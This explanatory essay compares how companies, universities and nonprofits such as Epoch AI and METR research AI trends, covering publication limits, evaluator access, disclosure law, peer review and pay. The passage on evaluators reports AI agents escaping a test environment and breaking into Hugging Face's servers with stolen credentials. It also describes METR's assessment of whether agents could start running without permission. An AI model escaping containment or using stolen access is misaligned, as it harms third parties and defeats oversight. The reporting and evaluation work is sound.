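Companies and universities both published least about copyright. The clearest gaps are in medicine and misinformation, where companies published well under half as much as expected. Companies published twice as much as expected on accuracy, although hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) are embarrassing for them. They may be more willing to discuss a fault they hope to fix by improving the model than a harm that depends on how people use it.

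Strauss and colleagues also found some evidence that published AI research fell broadly between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. This fits the staff accounts of tighter review. But they point out that DeepMind was also changing from a pure research lab into the developer of Google's Gemini models, so its staff may have written fewer papers.

Keyword searches miss papers that use other words. More importantly, published papers can't show what reviewers stopped. If a company has published few papers on medicine, its reviewers may have blocked others, or its researchers may never have started more.

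### How close outsiders get

Whether inside access is worth a company's limits on publishing also depends on how good outside estimates are. The largest developers now disclose so little about training that outsiders can rarely check their own estimates of compute. But companies do occasionally release other figures that outsiders have tried to estimate.

In February 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a typical ChatGPT request used about 0.3 watt-hours of electricity. Without access to OpenAI's electricity meters, it based the estimate on the probable size of the model, the power its chips draw and the length of a typical answer. That June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the average request used about 0.34 watt-hours. Epoch AI's estimate was 12% below his figure, while an older and widely repeated estimate of 3 watt-hours was almost nine times his figure. Altman didn't explain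 what he was averaging, so the close match may be partly luck.

Costs are harder to compare. The AI Index for 2024, using Epoch AI's data, put the cost of the compute for training GPT-4 at $78 million. OpenAI's Sam Altman had already said that the model cost more than $100 million, but he may have been including salaries and failed experiments, which the estimate left out. If he meant only the compute for training, the estimate was at least 22% too low.

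Outsiders may even have come close to working out how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, a question that seems to need inside access. Anthropic had disclosed that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa argued on METR's website that, under standard economic assumptions, individual researchers had plausibly become more than twice as productive. His argument relies on the natural logarithm of 8, which is about 2.1.

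A month later, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR was able to read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

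Kwa was estimating the productivity of individuals, so the two numbers don't measure quite the same thing. Still, he had reached roughly the right number using one publicly available figure and some economics. Access benefited METR by letting it judge Anthropic's wording. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is true of both 1.97 and 1.2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

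### Outsiders who sign an agreement

METR got its access through an agreement that set what its staff could see and publish. Agreements like this let researchers use a company's internal data without becoming employees.

In early 2026, METR made agreements with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a pilot to assess whether AI agents inside these companies could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI, and how fast it was improving. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that the agents could plausibly have started small operations of this kind but couldn't have made them very hard to stop.

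METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. Some companies had a right to approve the public report under earlier agreements, but none did in the pilot. However, a company could leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved the release of its information. METR also noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

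METR admits that its need for good relationships with the companies affected the work. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Those limits may be acceptable for a first joint safety assessment, but they would be a serious drawback in AI trends research, where much of the work is comparing developers.

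METR later spent longer inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information but allowed METR to tell readers when information had been redacted. According to the assessment, Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster.

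Readers can still see that METR's main estimate, a 1.9-fold increase in the rate of improvement, depends on the method used. Other analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4.

The confidentiality agreements that worried Sevilla could also interfere with what Epoch AI already publishes. Suppose its database estimates that a model took 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer tells Epoch AI in confidence that the true figure is 2 × 10^26. Epoch AI couldn't correct the entry without breaking the agreement. If it left the entry unchanged, it would be publishing a number its staff knew was wrong, and if it removed the estimate, readers might guess why. METR can write one report and explain what is missing, but Epoch AI has to maintain an entry for every notable model.

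### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also need employees who can explain what they are looking at. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that several of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical contact.

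Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

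Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and that she had asked IT to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press and said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

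Outsiders can't tell who is right because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. The company may have had different reasons for each dismissal, as Korbak's and Wang's accounts suggest. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, other employees now know that colleagues lost their jobs over sensitive information and don't know exactly what they did wrong, so their safest response is to tell evaluators less.

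The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR or give outside evaluators much less access. OpenAI has continued to work with METR. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company.

But their access is narrower than Altman promised. In September he said independent evaluators would get "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before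 any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that the industry has no standards for such work yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Apollo's publication terms. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

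Readers are better off under these terms than they were in METR's pilot, where a company could have left without readers knowing. But the rule on conversations could exclude things that only employees notice. OpenAI mentioned in its own report that fewer people were coming to some teams' office hours for help with experiments. If an employee had told Apollo this and OpenAI had declined to confirm it, Apollo might have found no document to prove it.

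### Disclosure by law

Better contracts would help, but a company can always refuse to sign the next one. A law could require every large developer to provide the same information, so none would gain an advantage over its rivals by being more secretive.

For training compute, a disclosure rule would be enough. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to record how much compute and time they used for training and to give regulators these records on request, but the public doesn't see them. A new rule could make developers publish the compute figure a year after a model's release. Competitors would learn little of use, because the largest training runs would by then be about five times bigger. Researchers could check their old estimates against the true figures, and Epoch AI would find out whether its confidence grades were accurate.

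Usage data need more protection because they come from private conversations. Strauss and colleagues propose several levels of access for high-risk uses of AI. Vetted academics could study limited samples, accredited auditors could see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could compel companies to hand over the rest. Companies and researchers would get some legal protection for taking part. But the auditors could end up in METR's position, knowing more than they could say, unless the law also gave them the right to publish their conclusions.

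The EU's Digital Services Act already gives researchers a right of this kind for the largest online platforms and search engines. Researchers who want to study risks to society apply to a national regulator, and if it approves the request, the company must provide the data. The company can object that a request would expose trade secrets, but the regulator decides. Researchers must commit to publishing their results free of charge. A similar law for AI developers' usage records would let a university economist study ChatGPT without OpenAI choosing the economist or reviewing the paper.

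Evidence about how fast AI is improving itself is the hardest to release, because the details could help competitors build AI that does the same. A regulator could read the full evidence and publish a judgment on whether the company's public summary was fair. In Anthropic's case, the regulator might have insisted that the summary say "roughly two".

Without waiting for a law, each company could provide better evidence about its publication review by reporting every year how many papers its staff submitted, how many it approved, delayed or refused, and what the papers were about. If OpenAI approved 90% of studies on the benefits of AI but only 60% of those on job losses, it would take about 30 studies of each kind to be reasonably sure the difference wasn't due to chance. A small team might need several years to produce that many. In the meantime, a researcher with a job offer could ask for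 the company's record so far and decide before starting how long they would stay without a first publication.

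## Whether peer review, prestige and pay favour one setting

University researchers need papers in journals and at conferences to get their next job. Nonprofits can put a finding on their own websites the day it is ready, and companies can do so once their internal reviewers agree. Much of the best-known work on AI trends was posted as a preprint and then submitted for peer review.

### How long peer review takes

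Epoch AI has presented three of its main papers at academic conferences, according to its job advertisement *Researcher / Senior Researcher*. METR also presented its time-horizon study at one, while AI Impacts published its survey of AI researchers in a journal.

| Paper | Preprint | Formal publication | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (Epoch AI's founders) | February 2022 | July 2022 | 5 months |
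| Data scarcity (Epoch AI) | October 2022 | July 2024 | 21 months |
| Survey of AI researchers (AI Impacts) | January 2024 | October 2025 | 21 months |
| Algorithmic progress (Epoch AI and MIT) | March 2024 | December 2024 | 9 months |
| Time horizons (METR) | March 2025 | December 2025 | 9 months |

Readers lost nothing by these delays, because they already had the preprints. Waiting would have been expensive. Training compute grows about fivefold a year, so someone who measured the largest training run and held the figure back for 18 months would publish a number about 11 times too low:

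5^1.5 ≈ 11.2

An estimate of a growth rate stays useful for longer than a record does. If compute is still growing fivefold a year when a paper comes out, the paper's estimate of that rate is as accurate as when it was written, even though every model in the paper is out of date.

Slow reviewers don't explain all of the longer gaps. ICML, the conference that accepted the data-scarcity paper, took about three months to review it. The researchers had submitted that version more than a year after releasing the first, and they had changed the main result. In 2022 they predicted that high-quality text for training would probably run out before 2026. In 2024 they predicted that developers would use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. The second version was better mainly because other teams had found in the meantime that carefully filtered web pages could replace books and articles,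 and that training a model on the same text several times was useful.

### What reviewers miss

Three or four unpaid researchers usually review each conference paper, and each of them has several papers to read in a few weeks. They can ask for a missing comparison or a more careful claim, but they rarely redo the calculations.

In 2022 the conference NeurIPS accepted a Google DeepMind paper on how developers should divide their compute between a larger model and more training data. This is the "better balance" that the MIT researchers later credited with much of the progress in algorithms. One of the paper's three methods fitted a formula to the results of many training runs:

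loss = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and E is the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove.

Two years later, Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed DeepMind's unreleased data from one of the paper's charts and got different values for the constants. They also noticed that DeepMind's margins of error were impossibly small. DeepMind would have needed more than 600,000 training runs to get them and had probably done fewer than 500. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so the margins were at least √(600,000 ÷ 500) ≈ 35 times too narrow. One of the DeepMind researchers then confirmed the error, which came from a fitting program that had stopped too early. The paper's practical advice still held, because the corrected formula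 agreed better with the paper's other two methods.

Reviewers at a leading conference missed a mistake in one of the field's most influential papers, which the nonprofit Epoch AI later found. Epoch AI could find it only because DeepMind had included a detailed chart in the paper. If DeepMind had also published a table of raw results, somebody might have caught the error within weeks.

Databases are even harder for reviewers to check. Three volunteers could have spot-checked the 100 or so models in Epoch AI's first study, but no conference could ask them to check a database of 3,700. Epoch AI instead relies on open data and readers' comments, and it revises its methods in public. In November 2026, Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry switched its capabilities index to a Bayesian statistical model. This starts with rough assumptions about how able each AI system is and how hard each benchmark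 is, adjusts both to fit the scores, and produces a range of plausible values instead of a single one. Epoch AI says this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

Comparing two systems directly helps because their scores tend to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose one system scores 160 and another 158, each with a standard error of 3 points. If the errors were unrelated, the first system would have a 68% chance of being better. But both scores come from the same benchmarks, so some of the error cancels when we subtract one from the other. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the chance rises to 85%.

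A drawback of revising an index in public is that a score quoted in October may be different in November, whereas a journal article stays the same, including any mistakes. Researchers who use a revised index also need the old versions.

Epoch AI also wants to review other people's work, and is advertising a new team that will assess and certify benchmarks and publish its findings. A paid reviewer with several weeks can run a benchmark and check its answers, which a conference reviewer almost never does. Such a check can find many errors, since 42% of FrontierMath problems contained one. But Epoch AI makes benchmarks too, including FrontierMath, so it would be judging its competitors, and someone else would have to certify its own benchmarks.

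Peer-reviewed papers help a university researcher's career, but a nonprofit researcher can do without them. Peer review seems to matter less for the accuracy of trend figures than whether outsiders can get the data.

### METR's time horizons and their critics

METR's study of time horizons has been peer reviewed, but people still argue about it. The critics' best point is that its tasks are too tidy. Each comes with clear instructions, and a computer can usually score the result. An employee's task often lacks clear instructions and can't be scored by a computer, and it may depend on a colleague who changes their mind halfway through.

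METR's researchers rated tasks for "messiness" and found that models did worse on the messier ones but had been improving on them at a similar rate. METR therefore concludes that testing on tidy tasks overstates the models' time horizon but not how fast it is growing.

A second experiment in the study suggests how much too long. METR paid outside contractors to fix problems in its own code, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as staff who knew the code. A one-hour task for a contractor could therefore be a 3- to 12-minute task for an employee. If METR had timed experienced employees throughout, and the ratio were the same for tasks of every length, the doubling time would still be seven months. But the models would reach any given horizon 16 to 29 months later:

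7 × log₂(5) ≈ 16 months

7 × log₂(18) ≈ 29 months

That error is large for anyone using the horizon to predict when AI could replace a particular employee, but it doesn't affect the growth rate.

A newer problem affects the growth rate as well. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, an advertisement from 2026, admits that the test is "close to saturation", meaning that the best models complete nearly all the tasks. Rearranging METR's curve shows why this matters. If a model succeeds at a share p of tasks that take a person t hours, its horizon is:

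h = t × (p / (1 − p))^(1/b)

Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours, there are 20 of them, and b is 0.86. A model that completes 16 of the 20 has a horizon of about 80 hours, and one that completes 18 has a horizon of about 206 hours. The two extra successes, which could easily be luck, would look like more than nine months of progress at the old rate.

METR is building a replacement, Time Horizon 2.0, which it expected to start using 6 to 18 months after the advertisement. If models' time horizons kept doubling every seven months, they would become 1.8 to 5.9 times as long in that period, so METR has to write tasks for models that don't exist yet. It also has other priorities, and another advertisement from the same year, *Member of Technical Staff*, lists the research stream on measuring and predicting capabilities as "currently paused".

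Reviewers in 2025 could hardly have prevented any of this, because the tasks were hard enough for the models of the time. A trend measure needs to be rechecked whenever models improve, and journals and conferences don't offer that.

### The standing of data work

"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work" (2021), by Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google, reports interviews with 53 people who were building AI for fields such as medicine and farming. Of these, 92% had run into trouble because somebody had neglected the data earlier. The paper is about data for training models, but keeping records of AI's progress is also slow and repetitive, and other people notice both kinds of work mainly when something goes wrong.

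NeurIPS opened a separate track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021. Someone who builds a dataset can now publish it at one of the field's leading conferences without presenting it as a new method. This has made it easier to get credit for creating a dataset, but not for maintaining one, which rarely produces another paper.

According to research that Houssard describes, papers bring academics recognition, recognition brings grants and posts, and these make more papers possible. Universities and grant-makers still rely heavily on counts of publications and citations, although some try to consider other work. An academic therefore tends to write code to get a paper out, while an engineer in industry can build a reputation on the code itself. A hiring committee may notice a web report if other researchers cite it, but a civil servant who uses the report to set a compute threshold adds nothing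 to its citation count.

A dataset can earn many citations if a paper describes it. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that its most cited paper was the original study of training compute. But those citations go to the people who wrote the paper in 2022, not to those who have since added thousands of models to the dataset.

Stanford's Digital Economy Lab wanted someone to build an index of AI's effects on the economy, including an online dashboard. The university clearly values the index, but it created an administrative post for the work instead of a faculty one. The lab's advertisement, *Research Manager*, lists the job under "Administration", with a three-year fixed term that Stanford may renew. The manager raises money, writes grant applications, acquires and analyses the data, supervises assistants and reports to a faculty director, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson.

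MIT FutureTech's jobs are also temporary. *Opportunities at FutureTech* lists three postdoctoral posts lasting one to three years, with AI progress among the topics. The one-year version is only for people who have already secured a later post, such as an assistant professorship. The page also lists a one-year technical associate post, and any extension depends on performance and new funding. These jobs suit someone on the way to a professorship, but not someone who wants to maintain a database for ten years.

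Epoch AI's advertisement, by contrast, lists its database of AI models and its trends dashboard among the institute's most successful projects, before mentioning conference papers. It also invites applications regardless of credentials, so people without a doctorate can get research jobs there. METR mentions that governments use its time horizons and that they were described in the *New York Times* as an "obsession". It is equally proud of producing one of the most positive results about AI's capabilities and "the most negative", an experiment in which AI tools slowed down experienced programmers.

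A university's standing can still help its researchers get access to confidential records, because a government is more likely to trust a university with them than a firm that sells AI. Stanford wanted its research manager to have Special Sworn Status with the US Census Bureau, which lets outside researchers work with such records. One of MIT FutureTech's junior economists will use restricted records on firms' cash flows and employment to study which businesses adopt AI and what happens to their workers. Anthropic can't learn this from its customers' conversations with Claude. For an economist, these records may be more useful than another AI company's usage logs.

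Prestige favours universities for people who want an academic career or need access to confidential government records. It favours nonprofits for people who want recognition for keeping a dataset accurate, unless they will later need a committee of professors to value that work.

### What the jobs pay

Anthropic is advertising a job closely comparable to Stanford's research manager position. Its *Research Economist, Economic Research* would develop the company's own Economic Index for $300,000 to $405,000 a year, while Stanford offers $116,966 to $150,114 for hybrid work and less for fully remote work. The requirements differ somewhat, since Anthropic wants a PhD economist with a strong research record, while Stanford would consider someone with a bachelor's degree and three years' experience. Anthropic also expects its economist to study the effects of its product and pricing decisions,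 so part of the salary pays for business analysis.

Other university jobs pay similar amounts or less. Stanford University offered a programme manager for the AI Index $139,741 to $179,496. MIT FutureTech offered $65,000 to $75,000 in an undated advertisement for a postdoctoral researcher to study the limits of AI performance. It added that MIT's HR department had "unfortunately" set these salaries.

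Epoch AI offered researchers $60,000 to $80,000 when it started. It now pays them $115,000 to $185,000, and senior researchers $168,000 to $300,000. METR pays much more. In March 2026, the pay range for its *Member of Technical Staff, Research* role was $250,000 to $450,000. A few months later, the range for what seems to be the same job was $285,548 to $503,116, a rise of 12–14%.

| Employer and job | Advertised salary | Midpoint |
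|---|---|---|
| MIT FutureTech, postdoctoral researcher | $65,000–75,000 | $70,000 |
| Stanford Digital Economy Lab, research manager (hybrid) | $116,966–150,114 | $134,000 |
| Epoch AI, researcher | $115,000–185,000 | $150,000 |
| Stanford University, AI Index programme manager | $139,741–179,496 | $160,000 |
| Epoch AI, senior researcher | $168,000–300,000 | $234,000 |
| Anthropic, research economist | $300,000–405,000 | $353,000 |
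| METR, member of technical staff | $285,548–503,116 | $394,000 |

The midpoint of METR's pay range is 12% above Anthropic's, and Epoch AI's range for researchers overlaps with Stanford's, so the large gap isn't between companies and nonprofits. But Anthropic's figure covers only salary, and any shares could easily bring its total pay above METR's. METR's jobs also suit engineers and machine-learning researchers, whom companies pay more than they pay most economists.

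METR says it competes directly with AI companies for staff, and its *Careers* page promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". At the midpoint of its salary range, its 25 technical staff would cost $9.9 million a year, about twice Epoch AI's total spending in 2025. Few donors could support many organisations at those salaries.

### Why the companies pay so much

The best-paid AI researchers earn far more than anyone in the table. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough estimates of $50,000 a year for a postdoc and more than $30 million, over 600 times as much, for a few people at the leading companies. It explains the gap with the economist Sherwin Rosen's theory of superstars, which says that small differences in ability produce huge differences in pay when one person's work can reach a very large market and several slightly weaker people can't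 replace the best one.

AI research meets both conditions. One improvement to a model reaches every user, and a company has the chips for only so many large experiments. Suppose it can run ten. A very good researcher might learn something useful from two of them, and a superstar from three. Hiring a second very good researcher doesn't help much if both researchers have the same two insights.

Measuring AI progress meets the first condition only in part. Everyone can use the same open database, but its owner earns nothing from its users and can't pay a superstar's wage. Maintaining the database doesn't meet the second condition at all, because two careful people can check about twice as many entries as one. Pay for trends research should therefore stay well below pay for building models, even at the same company. Someone who can do either will usually have to accept lower pay to measure AI,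 wherever they work.

The theory also implies that pay is a poor guide to how good a researcher is. If a company researcher earns five times as much as a professor, the professor may be only slightly worse at research, or just as good at the kind needed to study AI trends.

### What researchers give up in order to publish

In a 2004 study, Stern estimated that scientists give up roughly 20–30% of salary for scientific freedom. He had to account for the fact that the most able scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom, so a simple comparison of jobs can make it seem that freedom costs them no salary.

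Suppose a strong biologist has two offers, $150,000 from a firm that forbids publishing and $120,000 from one that allows it. A weaker biologist is offered $100,000 and $80,000 by the same two kinds of firm. Each would have to take 20% less pay to publish. If the stronger biologist takes the job that allows publishing and the weaker one takes the job that forbids it, someone who compares only the accepted jobs will find that the one that allows publishing pays 20% more.

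Stern avoided this by asking postdoctoral biologists about all their offers, including the ones they turned down, and comparing offers to the same person. In simplified form, the equation was:

log(salary) = the person's general level + c × freedom to do science + chance

The first term accounts for everything that makes one scientist better paid than another. When Stern included it, c was negative, meaning that jobs with more science paid less, even when he left out academic offers. The result disappeared when he omitted the term.

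Biologists in the early 2000s may have cared more or less about publishing than AI researchers do now, but if Stern's results carry over, someone with Anthropic's midpoint offer of $353,000 should be willing to take $247,000 to $282,000 for a job with more freedom. Epoch AI's senior posts can pay that much. Stanford's research manager post would mean a 62% pay cut, far more than Stern's biologists accepted. Joining METR would require no pay cut, though its staff can't publish everything that companies show them.

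Scientists also differ widely in how much they value publishing. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept from firms that differed only in how much they allowed staff to publish. Some wanted much more money to give up publishing, others cared very little, and a few seemed to see publishing as a burden. The more able scientists wanted more money because they cared more about publishing.

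An AI company that restricts publication can therefore hire cheaply among people who don't mind, but it will tend to miss the best researchers. This may be one reason Anthropic asks, in its job advertisement, for its economist to publish research. The survey is weaker evidence than the job offers Stern studied, because people can name any salary when nobody is offering them a job.

Sauermann and Roach also found that people wanted to publish for different reasons. They suggest that a scientist who accepts lower pay because papers will help their career may later want higher pay or leave. A nonprofit that attracts people with the chance to build a reputation should expect some of them to use that reputation to seek higher pay or another job.

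### Who moves where

Most new AI PhDs now go into industry. In 2011, 40.9% went into industry and 41.6% into academia. By 2022 the shares were 70.7% and 20.0%, according to AI Index figures cited in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026).

This doesn't necessarily mean universities hire fewer people. If the number of graduates doubled over those years, about as many stayed in academia in 2022 as in 2011. Zhao and colleagues also note that researchers increasingly move in both directions. But most of the knowledge about training the largest models is now inside companies, so universities that want to measure those models have fewer people who have worked on them.

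Epoch AI also loses staff, and they don't all go to the same kind of organisation. Marius Hobbhahn, one of its founders, left to start Apollo Research. In 2025 another founder, Tamay Besiroglu, left with three other employees to start Mechanize, a company that makes data for training AI to do people's jobs.

Mechanize caused a dispute as soon as it launched, because its stated aim was to automate all work. Some critics thought that people who had built their expertise at Epoch AI, a nonprofit funded largely by donors worried about AI's risks, were now speeding up what those donors feared. Others asked whether Epoch AI's research had ever been as neutral as the organisation claimed.

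Besiroglu's departure is weak evidence for the second accusation. He had led the correction of DeepMind's formula, and anybody can check that work regardless of what he did afterwards. The first accusation is harder to dismiss, because a donor who funds someone's salary also funds skills that person can take elsewhere. Sevilla answered that the institute is happy to employ people with different beliefs until their paths diverge. If former staff want to make money from work they did at Epoch AI, the institute may negotiate a fair price. That protects its property, but it can't charge for what people learned there.

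Universities and companies also lose people with valuable knowledge, but such losses do more harm to an institute of 30 people, especially when four leave at once. The same rate of departures also disrupts ongoing maintenance more than it disrupts a single study. If 15% of staff leave each year, only 44% of the original team will remain after five years. Written methods help, which is one reason to value Epoch AI's long documentation despite its small mistakes.

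People also move from companies to nonprofits, as Brundage and Cunningham did when they left OpenAI. METR's salaries make that move much easier for someone with a mortgage, but a nonprofit with Epoch AI's budget can match them for only a few senior people. Engineers and experienced researchers therefore earn more at companies and METR, while most people early in their careers earn more at Epoch AI than in a postdoctoral post. Universities best suit people who already have a permanent post, or who want one badly enough to earn less for several years.

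Stern's method of comparing job offers made to the same person would show how much pay researchers give up. If a researcher's two offers typically differ by 30% for reasons unrelated to the setting, about 70 people with two offers each would be enough to detect an average gap of 10%. Epoch AI, METR, Stanford and the companies could find most of these people by asking everyone they had made an offer to, including those who declined. Five years later, the same people could report whether they were still measuring AI and whether anyone had taken over the datasets they left behind.
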